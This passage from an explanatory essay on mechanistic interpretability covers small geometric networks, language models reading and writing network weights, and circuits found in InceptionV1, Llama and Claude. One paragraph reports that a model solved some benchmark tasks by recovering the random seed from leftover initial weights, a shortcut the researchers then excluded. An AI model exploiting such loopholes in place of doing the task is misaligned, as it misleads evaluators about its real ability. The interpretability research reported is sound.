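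−(π/2) · cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

which favours the right answer just where the main contribution is weakest. The bound on the integration would not have revealed this by itself, because it concerns only the main component.

ARC doubts that proofs will work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of many small errors, even if the errors are unrelated. ARC estimated the accuracy of one of the networks from Gross and colleagues' study by assuming that unexplained errors were unrelated. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but such an estimate can turn out to be wrong if someone later discovers a connection between the errors.

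### Several explanations of one network

All these tests can show that an explanation works, but another explanation might work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to check almost everything. Their first network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

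Researchers commonly look first for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations.

The alternative is to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate results inside the network. You can test a location by replacing its values with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, but found 159 locations that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

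Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. None of the networks had a unique explanation by the circuit-first method, and fewer than 2% did by the algorithm-first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

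The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit is what remains after deleting the rest of the network, and the whole network may not use the same method as the circuit. This objection doesn't apply to the algorithm-first results, which come from experiments on the whole network. Those results depend more on the task being simple. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, apart from noise, and many different descriptions agree on all four.

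According to Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest explanation would not necessarily leave only one, because several can be equally simple. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify every component it leaves out. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation.

The XOR network has many explanations for one fixed set of weights, whereas rescaling or mirroring the pulse network gives different sets of weights for the same task. The derivation for the pulse network meets much of the stricter requirement, since it covers the filter, both biases and every position in the readout map. It also has to fit signals that vary continuously, which leaves less room for rival explanations than the four input cases of XOR do. But nobody has searched for rival explanations, and the oscillations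 in the readout map already have more than one possible explanation.

### Applying the tests to the pulse network

The only test the pulse network has passed is the comparison of weights by eye. Dagès and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mostly to assumptions that do not hold in practice, but do not calculate how much each one matters. They also report no error for the designed network, no guarantee, and no estimate of the trained network's error from its weights. The network is small enough to make all of these feasible.

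A limit on the estimate's error can be proved for all pulses without noise. These pulses come in only 13 patterns, and for each pattern the filter's outputs are weighted sums of the two brightnesses, F and B. The ReLUs divide the permitted values of F and B into regions with straight sides. Within each region the estimate is a linear function of F and B, so the largest error must occur at a corner. Checking the corners for all 13 patterns, with the smallest and largest radius for each, would prove the limit.

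With noise, one can calculate the average squared error. For any particular pulse, the noise is Gaussian, so the value that enters each ReLU is also Gaussian. If it has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average output of the ReLU is

μ · Φ(μ/s) + s · φ(μ/s)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(μ/s) is the area under it to the left of μ/s. One can also calculate the covariance between two ReLU outputs, which matters only for positions at most four apart, because outputs farther apart share no samples. The readout weights turn these quantities into the mean and variance of the estimated radius, and the expected squared error is

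(mean − r)² + variance

Averaging this over the patterns, radii and brightnesses should reproduce the published errors of the trained networks.

However, this calculation would work for any weights, including those of a network that nobody understands. Success would confirm the arithmetic but not the account of peaks and drops. To test that account, the estimate has to rely on it. According to the explanation, noise reaches the readout map everywhere except where ReLU has cut the signal to zero. In the example network, the noise in sample j is therefore multiplied by

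¼ · (w_{j−2} + w_{j−1} − w_{j+1} − w_{j+2})

where the w are the readout weights, counted as zero wherever ReLU has cut the signal. For a radius of 0.25, the squares of these multipliers add up to 1.04, which yields the error of 1.3 pixels given earlier for a noise level of 10/255. Repeating the calculation with the trained weights would show how well the explanation accounts for the trained network's sensitivity to noise.

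An estimate of this kind also exposes a flaw in the design that a comparison of shapes can hide. The derivation ignores the false edges at the ends of the signal. At the right end the brightness appears to drop from B to 0, so the filter gives −B/4 and −B/2 at the last two positions. If B is above 0.2, ReLU cuts both to zero. The designed readout weights there are −0.88 and −1.01, so losing the usual 0.05 at each position raises the estimate by

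0.05 × (0.88 + 1.01) ≈ 0.094

or 3 pixels. Lowering the final bias would correct this for bright backgrounds but not for dark ones, because with a black background there is no false drop. An engineer could set the last two readout weights to zero, at some cost for the widest pulses.

The design therefore needs a correction before we can fairly compare its error with the trained network's. If the trained network uses the designed method, its readout line should bend towards zero at the last two positions, or its errors should depend on how dark the background is.

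Surprise accounting would take more judgement, since nobody has defined the count for this network. Its 39 parameters, stored with 32 bits each, take up 1,248 bits, which is an upper limit on the amount of optimisation. Checking that each of the 32 readout weights is within an eighth of the map's range from its predicted value would take about 3 bits per weight, or 96 bits in total. This coarse check may be enough unless the oscillations affect the error, in which case each weight needs a finer check, and every doubling of the precision adds another 32 bits.

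## Can language models read a small network's weights?

ARC's attempt to explain a network with 432 parameters stalled at neurons whose connections were too dense for a person to sort out. Language models might be able to do some of this work. In early November, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can tell what a small network does from its raw weights, repair such networks and write new ones. The paper calls this weight-space programming. The model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights accordingly, without training.

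In the simplest experiment, Astra was given a prompt containing the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a small computer game, and had to name the game without running any code. It named the correct game for all four networks. In another experiment, a network steering a simulated car needed to back up before jumping a ramp but never did. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Astra also wrote a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps.

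In the best-known result, Astra repaired a language model with 800 million parameters, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the edit mostly stopped this. Astra found the edit by using Python and running the model on practice problems. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone, all with networks of at most about 172,000 weights. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that the evidence for reading weights is weaker than the evidence for repairing or writing them, because it consists of a few correct answers about toy problems.

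### What the first layer gives away

The input format makes a game network's 17,253 numbers easier to read. Each network receives a grid of 10 by 10 squares with five channels, and the prompt labels the channels with roles such as "agent" and "obstacles", so every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. If the agent never enters a square during training, the agent weights for that square stay near their small starting values. Large agent weights along the bottom row mean that the agent moves there, as the paddle in Breakout does. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to turn these weights into heatmaps, and he thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games from them.

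*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game a network plays in 12 of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they do use the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games that the original study had not used. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, the agent hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra answered that it collects moles by stepping on them.

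Single successes can also be misleading. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model had named three of the original games. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in a little under 40% of 132 attempts.

### Turning weights back into a program

Networks written by a language model are much easier to explain. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the Breakout network that Astra wrote are nonzero. Many of those have values in the hundreds, so the units act like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to Astra and Opus 5.5 separately and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

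The two programs also use the same method. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. This explains the role of the weights but not their exact sizes, since many other values would produce the same moves.

Writing weights this way requires a method that fits into a short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same structure gives 97%. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network for digits. The model resorted to hand-crafted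 techniques from before deep learning.

### A benchmark with 210 tasks

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra far more widely. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in which a model must construct, modify or analyse small networks. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks, and Astra attempted each instance once. Astra could write Python programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train a network or fit its answer to a network's outputs. An instance counted only if simple standard methods failed on it.

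Astra passed 83% of the 1,461 scored instances. The results depend strongly on what determines the correct answer.

| What determines the correct answer | Scored | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 (100%) |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 271 | 256 (94%) |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 742 | 514 (69%) |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and the other two came from a task that supplied no weights. Astra passed all 478 instances in which a program had written the weights, including some where the units had been shuffled and rescaled to hide the design.

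Trained weights are harder to work with but often still readable. Subtracting the other instances leaves 976 with trained weights, and Astra passed about three quarters of them. The missing data seem to matter more than the training. Astra failed 31% of the instances with trained weights when the answer depended on unseen data and 6% when it didn't, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ. The 83% figure is also somewhat high because a failure counted only if a permitted solution was known to work. Counting the other failures would lower it to 76%.

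### A proof and a false assumption

In one WEBench task, two photo classifiers share the part that turns a photograph into a list of features. Each has its own final part with 128 ReLU units, and Astra had to merge the two final parts into a much smaller one without seeing any photographs. Its solution starts from the fact that the features are never negative. About 110 of the 128 units in each classifier also have no negative weight and no negative bias. A unit with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a bias of 0.1, for example, computes

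ReLU(0.5x + 2y + 0.1) = 0.5x + 2y + 0.1

whenever x and y are not negative. ReLU therefore does nothing in these units, whatever the photograph, just as it does nothing in the pulse network when the filter's bias is too large. Adding up such expressions gives another expression of the same kind, so one small linear map can replace all of these units. Astra passed all 70 instances. The task statement had helped by mentioning that some units were trained with non-negative weights.

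In another task, Astra had to change a classifier for 20 dog and cat breeds so that it recognised ten pairs of look-alike breeds instead. In the final layer, each breed has a row of weights, which the network multiplies by the features to get the breed's score. For each pair, Astra averaged the two rows or used a blend close to the average, and it failed all ten instances of the task.

A small example, not from the study, shows why. Suppose breeds A and B have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 4), both breeds in a competing pair have the row (3, 1), and a photograph of breed A has the features (1, 0).

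| | Pair A/B | Competing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of a single breed | 4 | 3 |
| Score with averaged rows | 2 | 3 |
| Score with the larger entry from each row | 4 | 3 |

A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging weakens the evidence for it, and the wrong pair scores highest. Taking the larger entry at each position avoids this. Because the features are never negative, the combined score can't fall below either breed's score. This rule passes on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found the rule by itself.

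Astra could have caught such mistakes by testing its answers, but it ran no network in 163 of its 243 failures. Sometimes it ran a test, but on inputs that couldn't reveal the error. In one merging task, it assumed without the proof described above that ReLU never clipped a value, then tested the result only on artificial images where that assumption caused no visible error.

### Newer models

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also compared eight language models on 30 instances, three from each of ten tasks. Half of the instances depend on photographs the models did not see.

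| Model | Passed, of 30 | Passed, of the 15 with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 4 |
| Three open-weight models | 20% or less | – |

The table exaggerates the jump from GPT-6 Astra to its successor, because the researchers picked the instances on which the older model had done worst and did not rerun it on them. Across all instances of the same ten tasks, the older model passed 59%. A rise from 59% to 97% would still be large, and the successor's results show that the older model's failures were not due to a fixed limit of the method.

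### Reading without tools

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) audited Claude Opus 5.5 and found much less ability to read trained weights. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave the model every weight as text. Without tools, the model had to work out what kind of images each network had learned to classify.

Some of the networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. The language model named CIFAR-10 with at least 90% confidence, but it could have done so by recognising a familiar pattern and recalling the class names, without understanding the network.

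To separate the two, Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This leaves the network's computation and accuracy unchanged. A reader that followed visual features through the network could still identify the vehicles at their new positions. The model correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 form a group, but answered that the groups match the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

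The model's arithmetic was often good. Some of the networks store running variances that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each training step. From values near 0.9³, or 0.729, the model correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. But it described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with familiarity with datasets, and finds no evidence that it traced the computation through the middle layers. Most conditions had only one run, and Ahmed acknowledges that tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader.

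These results don't contradict WEBench, which used a different model and let it write code. The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike. One WEBench task is to name the shuffled outputs of a classifier for 12 breeds. Astra passed only 2 of 12 instances when it was given three names or none, even though it had Python.

A replication with Opus 5.5 also suggests that code helps with structure more than with names. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the input and output layers from three small text models and let Opus 5.5 analyse the rest in Python. In all 15 runs, its answer included the component that copies earlier text. But when asked about the training language, it answered "English" every time, although two of the models had learned from Python code and romanised Japanese.

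### A test on the pulse network

None of the networks in these studies' main results measures a geometric quantity. The closest are small networks that draw circles, squares or triangles. Astra identified all three shapes in the original study, although it drew outlines and the networks produce filled shapes. Kundu trained similar networks, and Opus 5.5 recognised the square and the triangle in four of five attempts each. It described the circle network as a generator of handwritten digits in all seven attempts, including two on a copy with reordered hidden units. In one of the seven, it wrote that the strongest units "seem to trace a ring of varying size" but still answered digits.

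The pulse network would be a good next test. It is small enough for a language model to do the arithmetic even without code, and a known program generates its data, so the answers wouldn't depend on unseen data. The model would have to name the network's task and predict its mistakes, such as its wrong estimates for off-centre pulses.

Because Dagès and colleagues published their explanation in 2023, a language model might recognise the network and repeat what they wrote. A control like Ahmed's label permutation could detect this, using a second network designed to output ½ − r instead of r. The second network would have the same filter and biases, including the final bias of ¼, and would differ only in the sign of the readout map. A language model that relied on recognition would call both outputs the radius, whereas one that worked through the arithmetic would find that the second output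 falls as the pulse gets wider.

Language models can probably explain the designed network already, since half of its readout map is zero and the other half is a straight line. The trained network is harder because its readout map oscillates. A language model with Python could calculate how much the oscillations affect the error. It may be impossible to tell what caused the oscillations from the final weights alone, because the random initial weights and the order of the training examples also shaped them.

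Training sometimes leaves weights at their starting values, as it did with some weights in early versions of some WEBench tasks. Astra tried to use these weights to recover the seed of the random number generator and succeeded on 15 of 25 instances, which let it regenerate all the starting weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these solutions and rebuilt the tasks. The same method is unlikely to work on the pulse network, because the L2 penalty changes every readout weight during training. Anyone who wants to trace the oscillations back to the random starting weights would need to save those weights.

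## What small geometric networks show about larger models

Dagès and colleagues hope that their exercise will help people understand the deep networks in common use. Their results suggest that building a mechanism by hand is a good way to check an explanation, and that networks compute geometric quantities with parts one can find and describe. Dagès and colleagues themselves stress the importance of invariance and of the plateaux that create it. Researchers have examined pieces of much larger networks closely enough to test all three ideas.

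### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

InceptionV1 is an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Ten of them, all in one early layer, respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) found that each responds most strongly to a curve in one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Together with a few neurons that respond to two orientations, they cover all orientations.

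The weights show how this works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, explain that the curve neurons get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. A grid of 5 by 5 weights connects each earlier detector to each later one. If both have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at successive points. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. (Each grid is the product of two layers of weights, and it leaves out a ReLU between them.)

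In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build artificial curve neurons, setting every weight by hand. They then compared how the artificial and trained neurons responded to computer-drawn curves with many radii and orientations. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones across the whole range.

This comparison is of behaviour, whereas the pulse network comparison was of weights. As with ARC's designed version of its 432-parameter network, matching behaviour doesn't prove that the account includes everything the trained neurons do. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

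The curve neurons also have an unexplained feature much like the oscillations in the pulse network's readout map. They respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. This could be useful, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, or it could be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* considers several explanations without favouring one.

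The researchers expected to spend a week on ten neurons, about a thousandth of InceptionV1, but spent months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, the whole network would take more than 80 years. *Curve Detectors* responds that one can usually learn the main function of a group of neurons at a glance. That is true of the curve neurons, but it is a much lower standard than explaining their weights.

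Curves are also a favourable case because they are easy to draw and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the input. Elsewhere in InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five unrelated things connects to another that also responds to five, the connection has 25 possible roles, which can't be considered separately.

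### An addition module in Llama

Llama 3.1 8B is a language model with eight billion parameters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined how it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The researchers found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February.

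The task isn't geometric, but the representation of the numbers is. Each number has a position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model can then work out a separate, simpler sum for each circle, as in this example for 6 + 8:

| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
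|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The addition takes place mainly in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They fall into groups, one for each period, and each group moves the point on its own circle. A neuron in this layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU. In about 17 of the 28, when the question is about months, weekdays or hours, one sum depends on the starting value and the other on the number to be added. Multiplication suits the task, because

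cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons of this kind in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

The researchers also copied the internal values that represent the sum from one question into another. Copying them from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce February, and copying them from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Sometimes the answer was 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place for months because the sums are always small. The circles would have this effect because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle.

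The steering experiments changed the circles directly, by overwriting some of the model's internal values while it ran. The researchers located the circles using only addition problems. Then, in questions about months, weekdays and hours, they moved the points to where a different sum would put them. For "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers shifted towards those for the chosen sums, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

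At that size, steering shows the circles can control the answer, but not that they alone normally determine it. The copying experiments are better evidence on this point because they used values the model had produced itself.

The study also doesn't analyse how the model gets from the sum, 14, to the answer, February, and many of the model's mistakes seem to arise in that step. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the model's internal values into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model answers every question about months correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions overall when sums go up to 96.

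### The length of a line of text

Language models also have to measure length when they continue a text with a fixed line width. They receive text as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the input doesn't include each token's character count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit.

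The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Points on this curve are all roughly the same distance from the origin, and the count determines their direction. If the model instead represented the count by the size of one internal value, that value would need an enormous range to keep 150 possible counts apart. The designed pulse network also doesn't represent length by size. Its drop always has the same depth, and the radius determines the drop's position.

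The model then compares the count with the line width using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head takes most of its information from the tokens whose internal values best match those of the current token. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the match is best when the count is slightly below the width. Several such heads, each with a different offset, together give the number of characters left.

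Finally, the model compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the internal values for a count of 42 with the average values for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. They also used the account to make the model fail. Some of the heads that find the start of a line also respond to the characters @@, which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting @@ into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive pairs were also related to code.

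These parts are identifiable, but a single task can be spread across several of them. The outputs of five heads in the first layer add up to a rough character count, which heads in the second layer refine. The study doesn't explain how the model computes the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of more than one token.

Results from other models and tasks are more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models for four quantities, including bracket depth and indentation. They found such curves where the model can compute the quantity from the token itself. Where the model has to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a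 model's size alone doesn't determine how well it handles line breaks.

The Llama study and the line-length study name the quantities a model computes, locate the neurons or heads that compute them, and describe what those parts do together, but they do not explain individual weights. Llama's 28 addition neurons each have three lists of 4,096 weights, for a total of about 344,000, and many different values would fit the same description. Proposition 1, by contrast, specifies the pulse network's readout weight at every position, up to a few constants. A less detailed explanation can still be correct and can predict what happens when someone changes the model. It is also the only kind anyone has so far produced for models as large as those in the two studies.

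### Invariance and plateaux

Invariance matters in larger networks. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 respond to a curve largely regardless of its brightness, colour and texture, as tests with drawn curves confirmed. But their responses are less stable than those of the designed pulse network, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can alter them by several standard deviations.

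There is less evidence that plateaux create this invariance. One curve neuron is active in only 11% of cases, so ReLU's plateau makes the other 89% indistinguishable to later layers. But when the neuron is active, its ReLU passes the value on unchanged. Its tolerance of different brightnesses must therefore come from earlier steps, and *Curve Detectors* doesn't trace it to a plateau.

InceptionV1 also achieves invariance by combining channels. It has one series of neurons for dogs' heads facing left and a mirrored series for those facing right. Each series inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Similarly, the pulse network could handle both bright and dark pulses with a second channel, without needing an activation function with more plateaux.

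In Llama, the layer that does the addition for the months question represents sums of 9 and 21 differently, even though both mean September. Some later step produces the invariance that the task requires, and nobody has shown whether that step uses a plateau.

The closest match to the pulse network's plateaux is in a small transformer trained on Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the average is larger when lists are nested. A second head turns this average into a nearly yes-or-no answer. Its output is close to zero when the average is below a certain level, and clearly favours two brackets when the average is well above it.

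This removes irrelevant differences in the size of the average, much as ReLU removes differences in contrast from the drop. But the threshold comes from how attention divides its weight among tokens, not from a neuron's activation function. A long list adds many tokens that aren't opening brackets, which lowers the average, so we would expect the model to wrongly close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does, and ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

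There seems to be no direct evidence that activation functions with more plateaus would help large networks. The examples suggest that large networks can instead produce invariance by combining neurons or using attention.

### The case against transfer

Dagès and colleagues write that it is "clearly unreasonable" to imagine fully understanding every weight of a complex model in a complex real-world application. They point out that practical networks have far more parameters than they need, which may be a key reason for their success, whereas they deliberately made their own network too small. Their derivation works because a single filter can do the task in only a few ways. A network with spare capacity can do it in many more, and can spread one function over many neurons. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons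 that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons.

The pulse study itself contains some of the strongest evidence against transfer to larger models. Its 16-filter networks still had to measure a centred disk, and the data were perfectly understood, but the added channels kept the study from fully explaining how the filters work together.

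For most models, the data are also much harder to understand than pulses or disks. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They had not thought to separate the current character count from the line width, and they tested for straight-line representations. One such test accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count, although the model represents the count on a curve.

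Small networks can also mislead researchers about the algorithm a larger model uses. Feucht and colleagues established that Llama answers questions about months using ordinary addition, and found no circle of months where the model combines the month and the number. There was reason to expect Llama to move around such a circle, because small transformers trained to add numbers and keep the remainder use circles, and other researchers had found a circle of twelve months inside language models. Llama had learned to add for other purposes and reuses the same neurons for months, an option that a network trained on only one task doesn't have.

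The small networks were still useful in this case. Goodfire says its researchers would not have discovered the module without knowing from earlier work that language models represent numbers on circles. Some of that work was on small networks. The form of the representation carried over, but the steps of the algorithm did not.

### Partial and full understanding

Because small networks are hard to explain, ARC believes that researchers who want a complete explanation of neural networks have put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that networks with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to explain before the field can fully understand models with billions. Language models can also do the tasks ARC's small networks do, so anyone who can't explain the small networks has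 little basis for claiming to explain everything a language model does.

That argument is convincing for full understanding. Failure to explain small networks is a bad sign for large ones, even though success would not guarantee that large ones can be explained. But the argument doesn't show that partial explanations of large models are wrong or useless. Researchers can discover that @@ disrupts Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks without explaining every weight, and an engineer could look for a fix in the attention heads responsible.

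How complete an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. A partial explanation may be enough to understand or correct a known error. But the unexplained part matters a great deal when the purpose is to show that a model will never behave in a certain way, because that part could produce the behaviour. Even for the curve neurons, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out responses to a second, rare kind of image. They hope that explanations of small circuits can eventually be combined into reliable statements about a whole model, but admit that each explanation covers far less than the model's overall behaviour.

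Small networks have another use, even if their mechanisms don't recur in large ones. Researchers can use them to find mistakes in an explanation. For example, the pulse study's claim that only a first-derivative filter works is wrong, because the third-derivative filter also works. A similar mistake about a language model could easily go unnoticed, because nobody can list the alternatives. Researchers who study small networks also have to decide what counts as a full explanation, such as whether it has to include the oscillations in a readout map if these turn out not to affect the error.

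### Training networks to be easier to explain

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an approach between explaining tiny networks and explaining parts of ordinary large ones. They trained transformers with weights that are easier to follow by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. Dagès and colleagues used a single small filter for a similar reason, but sparse training doesn't fix in advance which connections the network keeps.

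To find out how a model performs a task, Gao and colleagues remove as many neurons and channels as they can while keeping its performance above a set standard, replacing each removed part with its average value. On 20 simple Python tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely impaired performance on its task, so the model was not using a second copy elsewhere.

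One circuit is small enough to describe completely. Its task is to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It works as follows:

1. One neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark.
2. Another neuron has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
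4. A positive value makes the model produce a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit has nine connections, each with a known role. This is close to the pulse study's level of detail, although the explanation doesn't derive the exact size of each weight from the task. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of what they connect to plays no part in this task. The corresponding number for the bracket-counting circuit is 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

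Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They also think more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's post of the same title (2025), asked how the method would scale to circuits such as those for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions".

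Researchers may be able to avoid this drawback by using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, along with maps that translate each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's value for the kind of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

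Sparse models also let researchers study individual weights in a network that does more than one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded which texts changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short description of when each weight matters, and the weight passed only if its description also held for new text. Between 12% and 31% of the weights in sparse transformers passed, a higher share than in ordinary ones. These descriptions cover only when a weight is needed, whereas the derivation for the pulse network also explains why the weight has its value.
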